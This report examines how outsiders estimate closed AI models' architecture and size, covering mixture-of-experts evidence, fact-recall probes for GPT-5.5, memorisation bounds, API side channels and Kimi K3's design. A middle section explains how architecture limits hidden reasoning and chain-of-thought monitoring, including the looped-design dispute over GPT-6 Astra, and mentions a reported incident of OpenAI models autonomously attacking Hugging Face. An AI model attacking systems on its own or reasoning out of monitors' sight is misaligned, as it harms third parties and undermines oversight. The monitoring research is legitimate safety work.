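Several other cases let us compare open and closed designs. In the table, "confirmed" means that the developer has stated the claim or that released weights show it, "reported" means the claim comes from unnamed sources, and "inferred" means someone has reasoned to it from other facts.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 is a mixture of experts | Reported |
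| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 are mixtures of experts | Confirmed, by Google |
| Gemini has the same architecture as Gemma | Inferred, and wrong for Gemma 3 |
| Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 are mixtures of experts | Confirmed, by the weights |
| Later Grok models have the same design | Inferred |
| DeepSeek independently found some of the ideas behind o1 | Confirmed, by an OpenAI executive |

The claim about GPT-4 comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published in July 2023. It describes a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters and attributes this to "many sources", which it does not name. SemiAnalysis also gives an engineering argument for sparsity. A dense model must read every parameter from memory for each token it generates. At two bytes per parameter and 33 tokens per second, a trillion parameters would require 67 terabytes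 per second, while a machine with eight H100 chips can read about 27. The argument is sound for such a machine, but OpenAI could have spread the model over more chips, and the parameter count still depends on the leak.

If the leak is right that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, it shows the risk of inferring a closed model's architecture from open ones. Meta's LLaMA and the other prominent open-weight models of early 2023 were dense, as GPT-3 had been. An outsider who relied on them would have concluded that GPT-4 was dense too. Mistral released Mixtral, the first widely used open-weight mixture of experts, nine months after GPT-4. Google researchers had published papers on very large mixtures of experts by 2021, so the research literature would have been a better guide than the open models.

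Google has said that its closed Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 models are also sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so shared Nvidia hardware does not explain why Google and DeepSeek both use this design. Google did not publish the number of experts or the models' total size.

Gemma is a less useful guide to Gemini than one might expect from Google's statement that it builds these open-weight models from the same research and technology. Gemma 3 is dense, while Gemini 2.5, released the same month, is a mixture of experts. This difference is unsurprising because the largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters and people run it on a single chip, where memory is scarce and a mixture of experts offers less benefit. The same objection applies to gpt-oss, because a lab designs a small open model for different users than its flagship.

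Grok provides the most direct test, because xAI released weights from models it had used in its own products. Grok-1, released in March 2024, has 314 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Mixtral, an open model, had the same numbers of experts, so it was a good guide to a closed model at that point. xAI released Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after newer models had replaced it. It still has eight large experts, whereas DeepSeek had been using many small ones since early 2024. An outsider reasoning from DeepSeek's models would have correctly inferred that Grok 2.5 was a mixture of experts, but would have expected more and smaller experts than it has.

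Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas. His remark concerns training, so it does not show that o1 and R1 have similar architectures. Chen had seen both methods, which makes his comparison more valuable than an outsider's, but he did not list the ideas or say what DeepSeek had missed.

Judging by these cases, a large closed model is very probably a transformer and probably a mixture of experts. The cases are much weaker evidence of the number of experts, the type of attention or other details of the kind published in DeepSeek's reports.

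### Reasons to expect resemblance and reasons to doubt it

Closed and open developers face the same costs, so a design that halves the KV cache appeals to both. They also read the same papers. Staff move between labs, and Raschka suggests this as a reason why their designs are similar, though he calls it pure speculation. He adds that nobody had shown an alternative that matched the transformer at this scale, and that most gains probably come from data and training. Elsewhere, he describes GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 as structurally similar despite the years between them.

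Similarity among open models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because their developers copy one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a scaled-up version of DeepSeek-V3's design, and Raschka reports that Mistral adopted the same architecture for Mistral 3 Large. Information also flows mainly from open developers to closed ones. Anthropic, for example, can read everything DeepSeek publishes without sharing its own internal papers. Closed labs therefore probably know at least what open designs show, and they may know a good deal more.

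Closed labs have more compute for experiments, which matters because a new layer that helps a small model can fail in a large one. The original hyper-connections, for example, became unstable in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test model, and finding such problems requires large test runs. A lab that can do ten times as many of these runs will probably find improvements that others miss. Closed labs also choose what to publish, and some results may never appear. Google DeepMind's reported six-month hold on strategic papers would by itself leave the public literature half a year behind.

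These doubts may matter little for a cost estimate. If a closed model uses an unknown attention design that saves 20%, the estimate will be off by about that much. The doubts matter more for some safety questions, because a single undisclosed change could reverse the answer.

### How architecture limits hidden reasoning

Developers monitor a reasoning model's written steps, known as the chain of thought, for signs that it is planning something it should not. This monitoring works partly because an ordinary transformer cannot reason for long without writing out its steps.

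To produce each token, gpt-oss-120b runs 36 layers in sequence. Each layer can read earlier tokens, but only what the layer below computed for them. Information returns to the bottom layer only as a token, so however long the text is, a chain of calculation can pass through at most 36 layers before the model has to write a token. To reason further, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

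The smaller gpt-oss model writes more than 20,000 tokens on average for each problem from the AIME mathematics competition. Each token takes a pass through the model's 24 layers, so an average answer can involve a chain of more than 480,000 layer computations, with a token written after every 24.

Other designs weaken or remove this limit. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If gpt-oss-120b ran its middle 12 layers four times, the longest hidden chain would grow from 36 layers to 72. A model that fed its internal vector directly into the next step would remove the limit, and all 480,000 computations in the AIME example could take place without passing through text. The vector could also carry far more information than a token. A choice among gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens conveys at most 18 bits, while a vector of 2,880 16-bit numbers occupies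 46,080 bits.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. They calculated upper limits on it for Gemma 3 and released software that does the same for other networks. They also found that mixtures of experts probably have less depth than dense models.

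The measure depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more specific definition. A token counts as a break in the hidden chain only if three conditions hold:

- the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating text or other material that people understand
- nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, such as continuous vectors
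- nobody has changed the model so that it reads the tokens as a different kind of data

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect the measure, even if it makes the written reasoning hard to follow. The measure describes how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not whether the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues found that among open-weight models, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

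Outsiders can read the files of any open-weight model, such as gpt-oss or DeepSeek-V4, to see how many layers it has, how often each one runs and what passes from one token to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines an open-weight Google model that refines many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. The paper calculates the model's depth from its architecture and concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought. The researchers caution that this may not hold for later models with different designs or training.

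OpenAI says it never directly trained gpt-oss's chain of thought to look acceptable, because doing so could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Outsiders cannot confirm from the weights how the model was trained, so they have to trust OpenAI's account.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to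 reconstruct what had happened.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring, and he promised to share more about Astra's architecture later. He and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to such architectural changes.

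Looped transformers can still write a chain of thought, one token after each full pass. Some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding of this, such as Kahn's statement that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation between tokens, just as adding ordinary layers does. A looped model might therefore need fewer written steps, as might any larger model.

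Looping differs from ordinary scaling in that extra loops reuse the same weights, so a developer can make a model deeper without making it larger. Each loop still takes time and computation. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. That concern is reasonable even if Astra has only a few loops.

The most specific public statement about Astra's depth is also from Pachocki. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, but if it had 96 layers, as GPT-3 did, the range would be 48 to 192. If accurate, the statement rules out a model that reasons internally for thousands of steps, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. But outsiders cannot check it, and it does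 not specify how many times any layer runs. The estimate of three or four loops in a forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, is speculation based on Pachocki's wording. Raschka also treated the reports of looping as rumour in September.

Looping would also make the usual compute estimate too low, because that estimate assumes each active parameter is used once per token. If half of a model's active parameters sit in a block that runs four times, training takes 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as much arithmetic as estimated. An outsider who knew Astra's active parameter count and number of training tokens but didn't know about the loops could still greatly underestimate its training compute.

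### Claude and the limits of outside checks

There are similar rumours about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, Wang (2026) calls claims that it is a looped transformer speculation, but considers them consistent with its result on GraphWalks, a test that requires a model to follow connections through a very long text. Mythos scored 80%, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is very weak evidence about the architecture, because looping might help with such a task, but so might better attention, more training on long texts or a larger model.

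Evaluators with private access can learn more, though they may still depend on the developer for information. In its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported no architectural changes critical to the risks it studied. It relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, including that there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed. METR said it had not independently verified these assurances, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

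Sheffield and colleagues ask developers to track and report the depth of their models using a common definition. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, from the architecture, the training plan and how it intends to run the model. Publishing it would give the public an actual number instead of a ratio to GPT-4. It would also reveal something to competitors about the number of layers and loops, but nothing about the experts, the attention design or the data.

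## Estimating the size of GPT-5.5 from outside

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 without publishing its architecture or size. Outsiders have tried to estimate its parameter count from its answers. By July they had produced three figures, and the highest was more than six times the lowest.

The first estimate came from Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li tested models on obscure facts and converted each model's score into a parameter count. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan then reran his analysis and corrected two problems. Li revised the paper in July.

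| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, April 2026 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan | 1.5 trillion | 256 billion to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, July 2026 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

All three intervals include the range from 3.2 to 8.3 trillion. This does not make that range more likely, because the estimates use the same method and much of the same data.

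### Why larger models know more obscure facts

A model can only give the year in which a small town was founded if it stored the year during training, because it can't work the year out as it would the answer to a sum. Li calls such facts incompressible, because better reasoning doesn't reduce the space they need. He cites research estimating that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year from a range of about 500 years takes nine bits.

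In principle this sets a minimum size for any model, but the minimum is far too low to be useful. For example, 1,400 facts of nine bits each come to 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters. A useful minimum would require counting all the facts stored in the model.

Li therefore relies on the observation that larger models recall rarer facts. Web pages repeat a few facts constantly and mention most others only a handful of times. A model tends to recall facts that appeared often enough in its training data, and a larger model needs fewer repetitions. If open-weight models show how recall grows with size, a closed model's recall gives an estimate of its size.

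### The 1,400 questions

Li used 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven difficulty tiers. GPT-5 generated 401, mostly easy ones. About 82% of its candidate questions fell into the two easiest tiers even when Li asked for harder ones, because a model cannot generate questions about facts it hasn't learned. Li took another 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from academic databases of computer scientists. The remaining 97 were mostly written by hand.

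For each question about a computer scientist, the model has to name the person's field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. A model that only guesses a plausible field gets at most half a point. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers.

Six landmark models determined the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and tier 7 contains the questions that none of them answered correctly. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark had succeeded where a larger one failed, which usually meant the question was ambiguous.

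| Tier | Landmark model | Example | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the Enigma Variations | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year Hunan Normal University was founded | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The research field of Peter Druschel | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 22.4 |
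| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unpublished) | The research field of Jeffrey Helt | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 2.2 |

The last column shows how accuracy rose with size among the open-weight models in the revised paper. Within each tier, accuracy stays low until models reach a certain size, then climbs and levels off. The climb happens at different sizes in the seven tiers, so average accuracy across them is close to a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

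### From a score to a parameter count

Li fitted that line to open-weight models of known size:

A = α · log₁₀(N) + β

Here A is the average accuracy over the seven tiers and N is the total parameter count in billions. The April version used 89 models, and the July version used 93, ranging from 135 million parameters to the 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The July fit gave α = 0.159 and β = 0.242, so a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, the average of the last column above. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among these models (R² = 0.910).

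To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved the equation for N. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly:

N = 10^((0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159) = 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion

The estimate is very sensitive to the score. One more percentage point would raise it by about 16% (10^(0.01/0.159) ≈ 1.16), and five more would roughly double it.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three. But the method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

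Li used these errors to calculate a 90% interval around the size estimate, which extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction, equivalent to about eight points of accuracy. The line predicts 75% for a model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size, 1.6 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.5 scored only 7.4 points higher. A model of that size with unusually broad knowledge could have achieved the same score.

The line is also least reliable where GPT-5.5 falls on it. No model scored above about 28% in tier 7, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% in tier 6, so it must have averaged at least 96% over the first five tiers. A larger model would have little room to improve except in the last two tiers. For the average to keep rising by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, the scores in those two tiers would have to rise by a combined 111 points. Among the open models, they rose by a combined 10 points or so. The tier 6 curve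 may well become much steeper above a trillion parameters, as the curves for easier tiers did at smaller sizes, but hardly any open models are large enough to test this.

### The scoring floor and the ambiguous questions

In the April version, a wrong answer lost one point and a refusal lost none, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero in a hard tier. Li wrote in his paper that he had kept these negative scores, but Sturgeon and Chan found that his code had replaced them with zero.

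Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right and 150 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40. Its score for the tier is (10 − 150)/200, or −0.70. A floor of zero raises its average over the seven tiers by 0.10. Large models have fewer negative scores, so the floor raised small models' averages more and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in accuracy corresponds to a much larger difference in size.

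Sturgeon and Chan's corrected line was almost twice as steep as Li's, with a slope of 0.281 compared with 0.147. A ten-point lead implied 4.8 times as many parameters on Li's line but only 2.3 times on theirs. Removing the floor alone lowered one version of the GPT-5.5 estimate from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

They also removed 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations. Other questions, such as the year Oxford University was founded, had no single right answer. Teaching there goes back to at least 1096, but its charter dates from 1248. With both corrections, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion.

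The ambiguous questions affected the estimates much less than the floor did. In July, Li removed 89 questions after his own check, and his estimates for the leading closed models changed by less than 5%.

However, Sturgeon and Chan's version fits the open models less well. R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7. They presented 1.5 trillion as evidence that the result depends heavily on the scoring, not as GPT-5.5's likely size.

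Li's July version has no penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. He also reported what other scoring rules would have given with the same data:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | Interval factor | GPT-5.5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effect | 0.910 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.936 | 2.6 | 4.1 trillion |
| 0.25 | No | 0.931 | 2.7 | 3.0 trillion |
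| 0.5 | Yes | 0.935 | 2.7 | 4.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | No | 0.905 | 3.3 | 2.2 trillion |
| 1 | Yes | 0.934 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | No | 0.830 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | No | 0.723 | 9.9 | 972 billion |

The first six rules fit the open models about equally well, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters, so the fit can't show which rule is right. Li chose no penalty because that leaves a researcher nothing to adjust towards a preferred answer. This is a sensible reason, but it doesn't make 4.7 trillion more likely than 3.0 trillion.

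The scoring rule explains only part of the change between Li's two versions. When he scored the April data without a penalty, he got 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, compared with 4.7 trillion in July. The removal of 89 questions accounts for little of that gap, so most of it must come from other changes, which included four more models in the calibration set.

### How refusals distort the estimates for Claude

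Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that answers wrongly, which lowers the estimates for cautious models. Li's July estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, run without extended reasoning, were 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Anthropic is unlikely to have cut the size of its leading model by four-fifths over two releases. Li points out that the later models refuse far more often.

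The two Claude Sonnet models he compared show how large the effect can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of tier 5 questions, while the newer Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and refused 85%. On Li's line, that 21.5-point difference corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size. Sonnet 4 might have answered most of the refused questions correctly if it had tried, but its refusals do not show whether it would have.

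A penalty has the opposite effect, because it lowers the scores of models that guess. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost never declines to answer. Without a penalty, its estimated size is 2.2 trillion parameters, four times the estimate for Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point and a floor, the estimate for both is 1.2 trillion. Li therefore treats his figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds. The problem is probably smaller when he compares models that refuse about equally often, but the Opus figures show that even models from one developer may not.

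### What Li conceded and what survived

Li accepted Sturgeon and Chan's criticism. He replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, that he should have reported a range, and that he had published the work knowing it was premature. AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and nobody else had reviewed them. Sturgeon and Chan could find the problems quickly because Li had released his code and questions.

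They considered the basic idea sound, and all their tests supported another of Li's findings, that newer open models answer questions about obscure facts no more accurately than older ones of the same size. In the July version, which compares 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points per month at a given size. An estimate based on reasoning scores would therefore overstate the size of newer models, while an estimate based on facts largely avoids this error.

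Li also found that total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge better than active parameters do, explaining 67% of the variation among such models compared with 41%. This is plausible, since all the experts can store facts. But Sturgeon and Chan noted that most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which left little variation in active parameters to explain differences in knowledge. When they compared prediction errors in the April data instead, the gap was much smaller. Predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active parameters.

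Wrong answers can also show which models are related. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both answered wrongly, which suggests that they share weights. For pairs of models from different developers, the median was zero. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each release shared less than 10% of its wrong answers with the one before. Li takes this as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model each time, though the comparisons rest on as few as 11 questions.

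### What price and speed reveal

Before Li's paper, outsiders usually estimated a closed model's size from its price and speed. A cheap, fast model probably has few active parameters, because the chips have to read all of them from memory for each token. Price and speed are much weaker evidence of the total parameter count.

The evidence from GPT-5.5's price and speed is ambiguous. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reports that OpenAI doubled the list price from GPT-5.4's $15 per million output tokens to $30. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) states that the two models generate tokens at the same speed, and adds that larger models are often slower. One might guess from the price that GPT-5.5 was twice as large as GPT-5.4, and from the speed that it was the same size. By Li's July estimates, it is more than four times as large.

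Speed also depends on hardware and software. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and increased its speed by more than 20% by dividing work among computing cores more efficiently. Predicting a second token ahead, as DeepSeek-V3 does, also makes a model faster without making it smaller. An outsider who didn't know about such improvements would underestimate a model's size.

Prices are even less closely tied to size. A million output tokens from GPT-5.5 cost $30 at the standard rate, $15 for requests that can wait and $75 for priority requests. GPT-5.5 Pro costs $180, although it scored less than one point higher on Li's questions. Outsiders also don't know OpenAI's profit margin.

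Li says estimates from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more, which is still narrower than his own interval. He suggests combining such estimates with his own, which could rule out some sizes if researchers distinguished active from total parameters.

### Lower bounds from memorised texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated only a minimum size. The test gives a model 4 to 24 words from one of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and has it predict the next word.

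Nearly every developer's training data probably contains these texts many times, so differences in recall should depend more on the model's size than on its data. Nikolić could not inspect the data but found indirect support for this assumption. The famous texts ranked similarly by difficulty across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts.

Nikolić combined each model's results into one score, z, and fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

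size in billions ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound. Nikolić got a second lower bound by testing whether the unknown model recalled the texts significantly better than each dense model of known size, and reported the higher of the two.

The lower bounds were correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models, but many were far too low. The bound was 405 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, and only 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, also listed at a trillion. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, the curve gave 302 billion, and the bound was correct only because Nikolić had halved the estimate. This result contradicts Nikolić's argument that an estimate based on dense models could never exceed a mixture-of-experts model's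 total size.

GPT-5.5 was not among the 21 closed models in the study. The study's lower bounds were 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 217 billion for GPT-5.3, and 111 billion each for GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. These are compatible with Li's much higher figures, such as 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4, because a lower bound doesn't limit how large a model can be.

Nikolić also suggests that OpenAI has stopped increasing the size of its models, but the evidence doesn't support this. MiMo-V2-Pro has the same bound of 111 billion and is nine times that size, so three OpenAI models with identical bounds could still have very different sizes.

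### Output scores and the hidden dimension

The methods above estimate size from what a model has memorized. A closed model's output scores can reveal a more exact figure, its hidden dimension, because a large enough table of these scores has a rank (the number of independent patterns in it) equal to that dimension.

Carlini and colleagues used this fact in 2024 to measure the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right. The researchers published three of them, including 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI asked them to withhold the other two, which were for versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model still in use.

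The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the measurement harder or more expensive. The earlier result therefore does not provide a way to measure GPT-5.5.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, examined how much an outsider can still learn. Their method, NightVision, needs only the probability of each token that the model actually produces and the time it takes to respond. With enough responses, the probabilities still contain the pattern that reveals the hidden dimension. To estimate the number of layers, the researchers use the response time for long inputs:

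time ≈ β × layers × input length² × hidden dimension + α

They fit α and β to open models whose dimensions they know.

Researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated hidden dimension was wrong by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 53% on average, even when the researchers supplied the correct hidden dimension. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%.

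The method also typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method. At GPT-5.5's input price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $2 million, assuming the API provided the necessary probabilities.

NightVision's size formula would probably fail for a model like GPT-5.5 even if its measurements were accurate. By default, the formula uses the proportions of a dense Llama model, which has about 13 × layers × width² parameters outside the embedding. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's exact depth and width, it gives 41 billion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion because it leaves out nearly all the model's experts.

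The timing formula also assumes that each layer compares every token with every other. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, which use a different kind of attention in most layers, needed a separate fit. Outsiders don't know what kind of attention GPT-5.5 uses, so they can't tell which open models to compare it with. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts models in commercial use.

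### Open models as a calibration set

All these studies depend on open-weight models. Carlini and colleagues needed them only to check a mathematical result, but the other studies used them to convert a measurement into a size, so their estimates are most reliable for models that resemble the open-weight ones used for calibration.

| Study | What it measures | Open models used | Largest | Result for GPT-5.5 |
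|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, July version | Recall of obscure facts | 93 | 1.6 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Nikolić | Recall of famous texts | 19 to calibrate, 16 to test | 405 billion to calibrate, 1 trillion to test | None |
| Carlini and colleagues | Rank of the output scores | 6 to test | 65 billion | None |
| Ellis and colleagues | Token probabilities and response time | 32 | 30 billion | None |

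Few open models have more than a trillion parameters. Li warns that his line has only two data points at the top of its range, and that estimates above a trillion are less certain than his interval suggests. His estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the size of the largest model in the set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model is also an uncertain reference point, because it scored 17.3 points higher with extended reasoning than without, a difference that corresponds to a factor of 12 in estimated size. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is not in Li's set, would add a data point near the top.

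Nikolić's method has a stricter limit, because its comparison with dense models can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense open model in the set. This may be why the bounds for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are so similar.

Data from more large open models would improve the estimate, but it would not correct for a consistent difference between open and closed models. OpenAI may train on more books and licensed text than open developers do, or show its models rare facts more often. If its models scored five points higher than open models of the same size, Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 would be double the true size. Heavy use of synthetic training data with few obscure facts would instead make the estimate too low. Li's interval doesn't account for either possibility, because it is based on differences among open models.

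For this reason he describes his figures as open-model equivalents. His figure for GPT-5.5 means that the model's knowledge is about what his line predicts for an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters. Its actual size could differ even if the line were exactly right.

One closed model in Li's table, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, has a publicly reported size of one trillion parameters. Li's estimate is 606 billion, with an interval from 189 billion to 1.9 trillion. The reported size is within the interval, but this is a weak test. Alibaba also develops many of the open models in the calibration set, so Qwen3-Max probably resembles them more than GPT-5.5 does.

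As with Qwen3-Max, even an exact total parameter count would not be enough to calculate GPT-5.5's training compute. The calculation also requires the share of parameters used for each token and the number of training tokens, and OpenAI hasn't published either. If GPT-5.5 used the same share as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 3%, Li's interval would correspond to between 46 and 460 billion active parameters.

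## Kimi K3 and Qwen Max: why some Chinese developers publish and others withhold

Estimates like Li's stay useful only if developers keep releasing very large models. In 2026 the largest releases came from China. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July, but Alibaba kept the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max private when it launched the model in November.

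### What Moonshot disclosed about Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. In the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company named the main components and promised to release the weights by 27 July, with more detail to follow in a technical report. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that developers could not inspect the model themselves until then. Moonshot released the weights on time and also published a 47-page report. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, a hidden dimension of 7,168 and 896 routed experts per layer, of which each token uses 16.

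Readers can check K3's size from its dimensions. All but one of the layers have experts. K3 compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before it reaches the routed experts, which halves the size of their matrices:

92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters

The blogger codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives the total as 2.78 trillion, so the experts account for nearly all of it.

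K3 handles long texts differently from DeepSeek-V4. In 69 of the layers, Moonshot replaced the growing KV cache with a memory of fixed size, a design it calls Kimi Delta Attention. Each attention head keeps a matrix *S* of 128 × 128 numbers. For every new token, the model first fades the matrix by multiplying each row by a factor between 0 and 1. It then corrects what the matrix holds for the token's key *k*:

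S_new = S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

Here *v* is the token's value, *Sᵀk* is what the faded matrix returns for that key, and β sets the strength of the correction. If β is 1, a query identical to *k* now returns exactly *v*. The amount of computation per token does not grow with the length of the text.

A matrix of this size can't return exact details from far back in a text, so the other 24 layers use DeepSeek's latent attention. Their cache grows by 24 × 576 = 13,824 numbers per token, about a quarter of what latent attention in all 93 layers would need. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache grows by only 4,924 numbers per token. K3's fixed-size matrices also take up over 200 megabytes per request, so codepointer calculates that latent attention in every layer would use less memory for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens.

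K3 also changes the residual connections so that each layer can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier groups of layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examined the released weights and counted 187 learned vectors that control this selection. One of them has no effect because the first layer has only one source to choose from.

Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2. This figure includes the effects of changes to the data and training, so it doesn't show how much the new architecture contributed. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in early November.

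### What Alibaba disclosed about its Max models

Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has usually withheld the largest, which it sells under the name Max. The Decoder reported that Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, has the same architecture as the open-weight Qwen3 series, enlarged to over a trillion parameters. The launch post, Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025), refers readers to the earlier technical report on Qwen3, which describes the type of design but not the dimensions of this model. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba's other top models since late 2025 were also closed.

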